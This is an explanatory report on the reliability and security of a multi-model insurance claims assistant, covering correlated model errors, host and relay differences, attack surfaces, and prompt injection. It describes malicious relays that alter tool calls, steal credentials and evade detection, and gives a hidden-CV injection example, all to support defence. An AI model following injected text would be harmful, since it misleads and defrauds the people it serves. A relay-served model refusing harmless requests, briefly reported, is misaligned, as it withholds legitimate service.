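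Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations make decisions with the same model or very similar ones. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. Similarly, if one insurer's model wrongly refuses a customer's claim or application, other insurers' models might refuse it too.

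### Do newer models still do this?

The models in that study are now old. The newest in its résumé test, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reported even stronger correlations in a forecasting test, but with models of similar age: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and they were about as high after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

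Some of the 0.74 to 0.82 correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, so those figures are not the share of mistakes that the models have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who answer close to 50% on every question will have almost perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. The résumé correlations have a milder version of the same problem.

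More recent models from different companies also tend to get the same questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a group of 15 models, the average error correlation between models from different families was 0.38 on a hard set of questions and 0.46 on an easier mixture. Within families it was only slightly higher, at 0.40 and 0.53. In a larger group of 67 models from 21 providers, all 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%).

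Voting runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation r among k voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

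Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

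### What shared errors do to a checker

Suppose models from companies P and Q answer the same 10,000 four-option questions, and each gets 5% of them wrong. An insurer accepts an answer only if the two models agree.

If the errors are independent, the checker is also wrong on 25 of the 500 questions the first model gets wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so the checker picks the same one as the first model about eight times. Only 0.08% of all the questions end with a wrong answer that passes the check.

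Now suppose the checker is also wrong on 40% of the questions the first model gets wrong, and that in 60% of those cases it chooses the same wrong option, as the average Helm pair did. Of the first model's 500 errors, the checker is also wrong on 200, and 120 pass because the two answers match. That is 1.2% of all the questions, more than 14 times the figure for independent errors.

The 40% is an assumption. It can be compared with measured correlations through a formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ and an error correlation of r:

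joint error rate = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each have a 5% error rate and share 40% of their errors, the correlation between their errors is r = 0.37, close to the cross-family figures that Chen and Kohli measured. Those figures came from harder tests with higher error rates, so they may not carry over to insurance questions.

| Error correlation | First model's errors that the checker also gets wrong | Wrong answers that pass, four options | Wrong answers that pass, yes or no |
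|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5% | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| 0.26 | 30% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.37 | 40% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.46 | 49% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The last column is probably closer to the insurer's situation. "Does the policy cover this?" is a yes-or-no question with only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer.

Even a correlated checker reduces undetected errors, from 5% to 1.2% in the 40% case with four options. But it also produces 680 disagreements that someone has to settle. The checker alone is right in 300 of them, the first model alone is right in another 300, and both are wrong in the remaining 80. If the insurer always used the checker's answer, it would introduce as many mistakes as it corrected.

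### How much agreement to expect

The 33% and 13% baselines assume that a model that doesn't know the right answer is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. But real questions have tempting wrong answers, and some questions are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) therefore argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline the researcher chooses. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study with the 60% result, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.

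Difficulty alone can cause much of the overlap in models' errors. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 41% error rate. Two models that have nothing in common except finding the same questions hard are each wrong on 5% of questions overall. Both are wrong on about 1.7%, nearly seven times what the simple independence formula gives. If the second model checks the first, it misses 34% of the first model's errors, which is most of the 40% miss rate in the worked example.

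Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, a method exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability from right and wrong answers. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation among the Helm models shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs.

This correction can also hide real monoculture. The method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it will look hard and the shared failure will be attributed to their difficulty. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement.

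The Helm result is therefore undecided, but the Hugging Face result holds up better. Its models fell into two clusters according to who had made them and what they were based on, and differences in subject skills did not explain the split. Kohli offers separate support by using people's disagreement to measure difficulty, since the models' blind spots can't affect it. On the main dataset, the nine-model panel fell 22 percentage points short of what independent voters would have achieved, and difficulty explained only about 7% to 14% of that shortfall. However, the sentences people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models.

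The dispute hardly matters for the insurer's estimate of undetected errors. As Knight and Leveson put it, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". A wrongly paid claim costs the same whether the models share a flaw or the policy was hard to read. The explanation matters when the insurer tries to fix the problem, because a model with a different background may help with a shared flaw but won't make a confusing policy clearer.

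### Where shared errors come from

Researchers have proposed several causes but have not established how much each contributes. The most obvious is that companies train their models on much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies may build on common base models, train one model on another's outputs, and test against the same benchmarks. Spiro suggests that training on human ratings of helpfulness also pushes models towards similar habits, and that their similar architectures may contribute.

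Some errors come from the task itself. Ron and colleagues traced one group of failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification about how to measure an angle. An ambiguous exclusion in an insurance policy could likewise mislead two models in the same way, even if their makers had trained them very differently. The claims assistant's two models also read passages from the same retrieval database, so if it returns last year's policy, both will base their answers on it.

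### Choosing a checker and supplementing it

The insurer can measure the overlap directly by running both models on, for example, 1,000 past questions whose correct answers its staff have confirmed, and counting how often both give the same wrong answer. This count is a better basis for choosing a checker than the lowest error correlation, since a very different model may just be worse. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by reading their judgements of true and false claims from their internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly.

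A test of a thousand questions gives only a rough estimate of how often models share a wrong answer. If 12 of the questions produce one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.1%. Distinguishing a checker that lets through 0.9% from one that lets through 1.2% would take many thousands of questions. As systems improve and errors become rarer, measuring them takes even more questions. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again whenever a provider updates a model.

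Comparing models in pairs doesn't show how often a majority vote among three or more will be wrong. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and each pair shares four of those errors. A majority vote gets four questions wrong if every pair shares the same four errors, but 12 wrong if each pair shares a different four, which is worse than using one model. An insurer would therefore have to test all the models together.

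Some methods find promising combinations of models with less work. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately, which indicates how much their patterns overlap. Pairs that scored as more different, after a correction for length and the mix of characters, tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups. The gain is useful but modest, and the tests did not cover models that use tools.

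Another inexpensive test is to ask each question in two opposite forms. If both models accept "the policy covers this leak" and "the policy does not cover this leak", they share an error, and a tester can detect it without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues found that such checks exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, depending on the dataset, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The test misses errors when models answer the two forms consistently but wrongly.

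Developers might eventually train models to fail differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically whether someone with a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. When errors come from random choices during training, training repeatedly with fresh random choices can make a joint failure exponentially less likely as the number of models grows, provided the training method meets a certain stability condition. Fixing errors that come from gaps in the data generally requires more data. For example, if the dataset contains no claims from houseboat owners, every model trained on it may mishandle such claims. The results concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody has yet shown that they carry over to large language models.

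For now, the most dependable addition to a second model is a check that doesn't use a model. Ordinary code can confirm that the policy was in force on the date of the damage, that the payment is below the policy limit and matches the invoice total, and that nobody has already paid the invoice. The code has bugs too, but they are unlikely to coincide with a language model's misreading of an exclusion. It must take its facts from the insurer's own records, though, because it won't detect a date that a model extracted wrongly.

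Code can't decide whether a leak was slow, so a person still has to answer some questions. If staff review only the cases where the models disagree, they will miss every error the models share. In the worked example, the two models agreed on 9,320 answers, of which 120, or about one in 78, were wrong. The insurer can find such errors only if its staff also review a random sample of the answers on which the models agree.

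## When the model delivered differs from the model tested

Even careful tests show only how the insurer's two models ran on the day of the test. Customers who file claims later get whatever is running under the same names at that time. A model's name refers at most to a set of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Running them also takes hardware, software, settings and instructions, and a supplier can change any of these without changing the name. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the choice of API provider among the reasons two scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare.

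### What can change behind a name

Hosts often reduce a model's numerical precision to save money. If a developer releases weights that take up 16 bits each, a host can round them to 8 or 4 bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). This usually makes no visible difference, but if "covered" has a probability of 0.401 and "excluded" 0.399, a small error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer builds on whichever word is chosen. Sometimes the original already has low precision, as with gpt-oss-120b, much of which OpenAI released in a 4-bit format. Willison notes that knowing a host's precision may not be enough to predict how well the model will perform.

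The chat template, the code that joins the standing instructions, user messages and tool descriptions into the single stream of text a model reads, can also differ. A model trained on one arrangement may handle another badly, particularly when it has to call a tool in an exact format. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of the widely used model-serving program vLLM, advises Kimi K2 users to choose copies with templates newer than a certain update. Two hosts with identical weights could therefore behave differently because one has an old template.

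Some differences come from settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many users' complaints about poor benchmark scores to the wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, then fixed the values of two of those settings on its own service, tested other hosts, and found widespread gaps between their results and its own. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it has an interest in that finding, but independent measurements also show large gaps.

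A supplier can also install new serving software overnight, add hidden instructions to every request, or send requests to a cheaper model and return its answers under the name of the model the customer asked for.

### One model at several hosts

These effects are easy to measure in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, because many companies host the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, began comparing hosts' accuracy in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own machines with the developer's recommended settings, gives each host the same tests, and reports the host's score as a percentage of the score from its own run.

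Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three equally weighted tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions, and 25 questions that each require reading about 100,000 tokens of documents. The company runs every test several times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each host. The company treats a host as matching the reference if the interval includes the reference score.

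Artificial Analysis lists 15 hosts for gpt-oss-120b. Some hosts scored 22% on the tool-calling tasks, compared with 37% for the reference. The hosts parsed and formatted tool calls differently. Some GLM-5.2 hosts cut responses off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive hosts scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro hosts matched the reference.

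The company chose difficult tasks to separate good hosts from bad ones, so the insurer would probably see smaller gaps on routine questions about cover. Hosts also keep changing their software, so each result describes a host only at the time it was tested.

Customers can learn little about these differences from price. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the last quarter of 2025 collected by AI Ping, an aggregator that routes requests among hosts. Most hosts' listed prices for popular models were close to the developer's own, but their speed, error messages and context windows (the most text a model can take in) varied widely. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits when customers believe the choice of host matters. Still, a customer who reaches an open-weight model through an aggregator should find out which host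 handles its requests and whether that can change from one request to the next.

### One provider on three kinds of hardware

Closed models can also vary. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and tries to keep quality the same on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse.

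| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code triggered a compiler bug on TPUs | 25–26 August | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

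The compiler bug came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's software calculated next-token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor works natively in 32-bit ones. The compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converted only some operations to 32-bit. Different operations could then produce different answers for which token was most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out.

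Anthropic had installed a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

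The effect on customers depended heavily on where they bought the model. The misrouting affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Neither platform had the two TPU faults. A company that tested Sonnet 4 on Bedrock and then bought it directly from Anthropic could have received noticeably worse answers under the same name.

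Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened the investigation that found the faults only late that month. Its evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The misrouting was also rare at first. If it lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on the 0.8% of requests it initially affected, average accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points, for example from 95% to 94.92%. Reliably detecting a change that small would take more than a million fresh test questions before the change and as many after it.

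A small average can still mean serious trouble for some customers. Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, and about 30% of users of its coding tool, Claude Code, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that these were purely infrastructure bugs. They arose from routine changes of the kind providers constantly make without renaming a model. The company said it would start continuous quality tests on the systems its customers use.

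### What a relay can read and change

A relay adds another company between the customer and the provider. People use relays for lower prices, easier payment, or access to models unavailable in their region.

Encryption doesn't keep a customer's data secret from a relay. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts data between two computers, and the customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the relay decrypts each request and opens a separate connection to the provider. The relay therefore holds the whole exchange in readable form, including uploaded documents, tool descriptions and any passwords in the text. The insurer's own gateway has the same access, but the insurer controls it.

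A dishonest relay can copy this information, add instructions, substitute another model or overstate the number of tokens. It can also rewrite a tool call after the model has produced it. If company P's model requested a payment to a claimant, a relay could replace only the account number. The format would still be correct, so the application might well accept it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested four coding agents with malicious tool calls inserted this way, and none stopped them without additional safeguards.

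Relays can also buy access from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a request that goes from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao to an aggregator, then to OpenRouter, and then to the model's host. The customer chooses only the reseller and cannot see the rest. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that if one relay alters a tool call, the others cannot detect the change.

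The insurer buys directly from company P and cloud B, so it has not chosen to use a relay. But its guardrail vendor could be using one, just as the vendor uses cloud B without the insurer's knowledge.

### Malicious relays

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays for *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent to each relay and let the agent carry out every tool call the relay returned, inside an isolated sandbox. They also planted credentials in the traffic and watched for anyone using them.

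Nine relays, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Eighteen free relays abused credentials. Seventeen of them used the planted keys to Amazon's cloud, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

Two of the nine relays that inserted code took steps to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent ran commands without human approval on projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. Both would have passed a short test.

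Even an honest relay can expose its customers if it buys capacity from a bad one. Researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and relay operators or others began sending real users' traffic through them. The decoys received 440 coding sessions containing 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

Most of the 428 relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not cover services for large companies. Its figures therefore describe the cheap end of the market, not relays in general.

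### Altered answers and surplus tokens

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for less dramatic problems at 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API.

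They flagged a relay if its accuracy on either model differed from the official version's by a statistically significant amount, after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also flagged relays with gaps of at least 20 percentage points on somewhat weaker evidence.

| Relay's price | Flagged in the first round | Flagged 11 to 18 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Below the official price | 7 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
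| Same or higher | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The cheaper relays look worse, but the evidence is not conclusive. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The researchers also enlarged their non-random sample after seeing results from a pilot of four cheap relays.

Some individual gaps were too large to dismiss. One cheap relay got only 41% of the Opus questions right, compared with 100% for the official API.

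The retest covered 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine had a flag both times, five lost theirs and two gained one. Some of the lost flags were based on gaps small enough to appear or disappear by chance, but one relay's deficit on Astra shrank from 18 percentage points to 1. Another relay, which charged the official price, went from no deficit on Astra to one of 25 points. In the second round, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, although it answered the same questions correctly on other attempts. It may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

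A flag does not prove substitution, because a changed instruction can have a similar effect. In an early pilot, the official Opus model got 6 of 40 questions right when the researchers told it to refuse explicitly if it didn't know an answer. It got 20 right after they removed that instruction.

The lack of a flag doesn't rule out substitution either. The researchers simulated a relay that replaced some Astra answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged the substitution in only 4% of simulations when a quarter of the answers came from Luna, and in 78% when half did.

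Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question, the official API counted 36 tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. Of those, 4,224 were cached, meaning that they repeated text from earlier requests. Either a long hidden instruction at the start of every request or false accounting would produce this pattern.

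The researchers could check charges against account balances at six relays. Only one of these was among the five with large token surpluses, and it charged for the extra tokens. At its price for cached Astra tokens, 4,224 of them cost about 0.06 cents per request. An insurer would worry more about the possibility that a stranger is giving its model instructions than about the bill.

Four relays returned tool calls for requests that expressly prohibited them, which the official APIs never did. One relay produced 24 of the 30 calls. All 30 named a dummy tool the researchers had included in their requests, and none appeared in the second round. The records do not show whether the relays added the calls or the models ignored the instruction.

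Wu and colleagues also examined 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions and confirmed no malicious insertions. This is compatible with the nine malicious relays that Liu and colleagues found, because if one paid relay in 28 is malicious, a sample of 20 will contain none about half the time. Wu and colleagues also chose services with English-language websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, whereas most of the relays Liu and colleagues tested were free.

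The tests differed as well. Wu and colleagues sent each relay more than 50 requests, so they might have outlasted the delay that one malicious relay used. But they sent separate questions and never executed the replies, so they would not have triggered a relay that was waiting for an unsupervised coding session. They also did not test whether relays stole credentials.

### Checking what was delivered

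A customer can start by comparing a service's answers with those from the official service, as Wu and colleagues did. The customer sends both services the same questions with the same settings, has the answers graded by someone who doesn't know which service produced them, and repeats the comparison later. This shows whether the service behaves differently on those questions, but not why. The customer needs paid access to both services but no cooperation from the relay or the provider. For an open-weight model, the customer can run its own reference copy. Kimi's set of six tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

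Statistical tests of output distributions can detect differences that don't change whether an answer is right. Models choose their words partly at random, so a tester sends the same prompt many times and compares how often each response appears. Suppose the official model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question about cover 70% of the time and the delivered model 60% of the time. With 100 responses from each, random variation in the gap is typically about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is weak evidence that the models differ. With 1,000 from each, the variation is about 2 points and the difference is clear. If the relay substitutes the other model in only a quarter of requests, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points, and the tester needs about 16 times as many responses to detect it as reliably.

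Wu and colleagues describe a variant that uses a local copy of the model to score the delivered responses and checks how they rank. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test needs no help from the relay, but it needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use it for closed models such as Claude. Any of these tests can fail if a relay recognises the test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model.

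Signed responses would let customers detect tampering. The provider would attach a digital signature covering the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the customer's request. The customer would check the signature with the provider's public key before acting on the response. A valid signature would prove that the provider issued those fields in reply to that request and that nobody had altered them since. It would not prove that the provider ran the model it named or counted the tokens correctly, and it would not stop a relay from copying secrets.

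Signing tool calls requires the provider's cooperation, and Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did it, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. A gateway that replaces personal data with placeholders, like PayPal's, would have to check the signature before restoring the data.

Attested hardware can protect the contents of requests as well. It runs a program in an enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the exact program, and the customer checks that the fingerprint matches the expected one before sending anything. Xie and colleagues built a relay called AEGIS that handles readable text only inside an enclave and passes it on unchanged. The operator can still choose provider accounts and bill customers. Customers must trust 851 lines of code, and the relay adds about six milliseconds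 to each request.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe, so someone must also inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design does not cover attacks that extract secrets from the physical behaviour of the chip. AEGIS needs the relay operator's cooperation but not the provider's. It assumes that the provider is honest, so if the provider ran the wrong model, AEGIS would deliver that model's answer unaltered. Checking the model's computation would require the host to cooperate too.

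| Check | Who must cooperate | Could it detect a serving fault like Anthropic's? | Could it detect a tool call altered by a relay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with official answers | Nobody | Yes, if the fault is common enough and the reference doesn't share it | Only if the relay alters the test responses |
| Statistical test of outputs | Nobody | Yes, with enough responses and a sound reference | Only if the relay alters the test responses |
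| Signed responses | The provider | No | Yes |
| Attested relay | The relay operator | No | It prevents the operator from making the change |

### When the claims assistant switches models

If company P's service fails and the gateway starts sending claims to company Q's model, the assistant stays available. But customers now get answers from a model that may behave differently from P's, even if it is just as accurate.

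The delivered model may refuse different requests than the tested one. Company Q may have trained its model to be more cautious about injuries, so a customer who mentions a burned hand is told to see a doctor but gets no answer about cover. A service can refuse many requests while appearing to work normally. In the second round, one relay that Wu and colleagues tested refused 29 of 135 harmless requests for Opus, while the official API refused one.

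Output formats can cause trouble even when the answer is right. If the application needs the amount as 1250 and the backup writes "1,250.00", a program with strict format checks will reject the payment, while one with looser checks might read only up to the comma and pay 1.

The backup may also use tools differently. It might request a payment before it has read the invoice, or tell the customer the money is on its way without having requested a payment. If its context window is smaller, a long policy and a long conversation may no longer fit, and the gateway or the host might cut off the passage containing the exclusion.

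The backup's host may not accept the same request format. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, on average, about 12 supported a given model through OpenAI's interface format, but fewer than four through Anthropic's. When a request failed, some hosts still returned the standard success code with an empty reply or an error message inside, which a gateway could mistake for a successful fallback.

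These problems are easy to miss in monthly averages. If the primary model is down 0.5% of the time, the backup handles about one claim in 200. If the backup mishandled an extra 10% of those claims, the assistant's overall error rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. The insurer therefore needs to record which model handled each claim and review the backup's claims separately.

It can also give the backup model fewer powers. During an outage, the backup could answer questions and collect documents, while payments waited for a member of staff or for company P's model to return. Some customers would wait longer for their money, but the backup could not send it to the wrong person by calling the payments tool incorrectly.

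## How joining components changes the attack surface

Keeping the payments tool away from the backup model guards against mistakes and gives an attacker one less way to reach the money. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points where someone could break into a system, interfere with it or take data from it.

A model service used alone has a fairly small attack surface. An outsider can send it hostile prompts, steal a customer's key, or attack the provider's machines and staff. A hostile prompt may produce a harmful answer, but the answer has no effect until a person or, as in the claims assistant, a program acts on it.

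### What joining the parts adds

The assistant's model receives text from customers' messages, uploaded documents, the retrieval database and the tool servers' replies. It also receives a written description of each tool, usually from the company that runs the tool, which helps it decide when to call the tool. Anyone who can change any of this text can try to influence the model, even without an account on the insurer's website.

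Eight components could form 28 pairs. The insurer's design has only seven direct connections, because nearly everything passes through the application, but a component can still influence others it isn't directly connected to. The document-processing company has no direct connection to company P, yet its text reaches company P's model through the application and the gateway. Yang and colleagues' *SoK* (2026), a survey of what agents load while they run, adds that such dependencies are hard to list. An agent may pick up a web page, a document or even a new tool in the middle of a task, whereas developers of ordinary software choose their code libraries before release and can check them.

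Anyone who can influence the model can, in effect, use the application's permissions. The insurer has given the application a credential for the payments server, and the application uses it whenever the model outputs a payment request. Someone who steers the model can therefore spend the insurer's money.

Each provider also relies on checks it assumes the others make. The document-processing company may assume the insurer treats its transcripts as untrusted text, while the insurer assumes the document-processing company rejects suspicious files. The payments company assumes the insurer has verified the claim. All three can keep to their contracts without anyone checking whose bank account appears on the invoice.

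### One failure or two

Suppose that attackers have a 2% chance of compromising each of the eight components in a given year, and that these events are independent. The chance that they compromise at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁸ = 14.9%

If two particular controls each have an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that both are compromised that year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. An attack that needs both to fail at the same moment is even less likely to be possible, because the two compromises may be months apart.

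The 14.9% chance applies when any one component is enough to cause the harm, and the 0.04% chance applies when an attacker must defeat two controls that share no weakness. A single system can contain both arrangements, so the insurer has to work out the chance of each kind of harm separately.

Seven of the insurer's components could cause a fraudulent payment. The exception is the guardrail, which only checks draft answers. Suppose the payments server also requires approval from a separate program, which compares the destination account with the one in the customer's policy record. This program has its own 2% chance of compromise. If it runs on cloud A, an attacker who controls cloud A can defeat both the application and the check.

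| Design | Yearly chance of a fraudulent payment |
|---|---|
| Any of seven components is enough | 13.2% |
| Payment also needs an approval from a program on cloud A | 4.1% |
| Payment also needs an approval from a program hosted elsewhere | 2.2% |

The payments server accounts for 2.0 of the last 2.2 percentage points, because it sends the money and no earlier check can limit what it does. A third check in front of it would make almost no difference.

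The 2% is only an illustration, and it is a poor assumption that attacks on different components are independent. If components share a key or a software package, one theft can give an attacker access to several of them, as the compromises of the gateway package LiteLLM showed. Sharing makes it less likely that any component is compromised in a given year, but far more likely that all of them are. If all eight components were always compromised together, the chance of any compromise would drop from 14.9% to 2%, but the chance of losing all eight would rise from almost zero to 2%.

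Attackers also look for the weakest component. If one of eight components has a 9% chance of compromise and the others have 1% each, the average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one compromise is about 15%. Lowering the weak component's risk to 1% would cut that chance to less than 8%.

### A classification of attacks

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on compound AI systems by which of five security properties the attacker violates, what access the attacker has, and the kind of weakness involved.

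| Property | What it requires | A violation in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Secret data stays secret | An attacker reads the stored policy documents |
| Integrity | Nobody alters the components or the data passing between them | Someone rewrites an exclusion in the retrieval database |
| Safety | The system doesn't produce harmful or incorrect content | The assistant tells a customer to enter a flooded room with the power on |
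| Availability | Nobody interferes with the running of the system | An attacker overloads the guardrail, so the assistant stops |
| Authorisation | Nobody gains access they shouldn't have | A customer opens another customer's claim |

The categories overlap. Banerjee and colleagues count replacing a model with an inferior one as a violation of availability, though the insurer would probably notice it as a rise in wrong answers.

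They distinguish three levels of access. A remote attacker can only send queries or add files, as any claimant can. A privileged attacker controls some of the components or has administrative rights over something like the retrieval database. A hardware attacker can exploit the machines, for example by renting space on the same computer or entering the data centre. The same team's 2024 *SoK* treated these two kinds of hardware access as separate levels. The distinction matters to a company that rents its computers, because it has to worry about both other tenants and the cloud provider's staff.

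An attacker can move up these levels, for instance by using a bug to turn a customer's access into an administrator's. Every provider the insurer adds also has employees who already have privileged access to at least one component.

The weaknesses in a compound AI system may lie in its models, software or hardware. Models can have hidden backdoors, reveal their training data, or be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The software around them has ordinary bugs, and the hardware can leak information through timing or suffer memory errors. *Cascade* demonstrates that an attacker can combine weaknesses in different layers to defeat safeguards that would stop each attack alone. It collects 100 papers on attacks against models and 100 publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities, and uses them as input to a search procedure. The collection shows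 what kinds of weakness exist but doesn't measure how often attackers use them.

### Instructions hidden in data

For the claims assistant, the most important weakness in the model layer is prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process as data, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The post warns security engineers against likening prompt injection to SQL injection.

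SQL injection is an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single stream of tokens and predicts the next one in the same way whether the text came from the insurer or from a stranger's invoice. Developers can make attacks on language models harder by marking untrusted text and training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent them.

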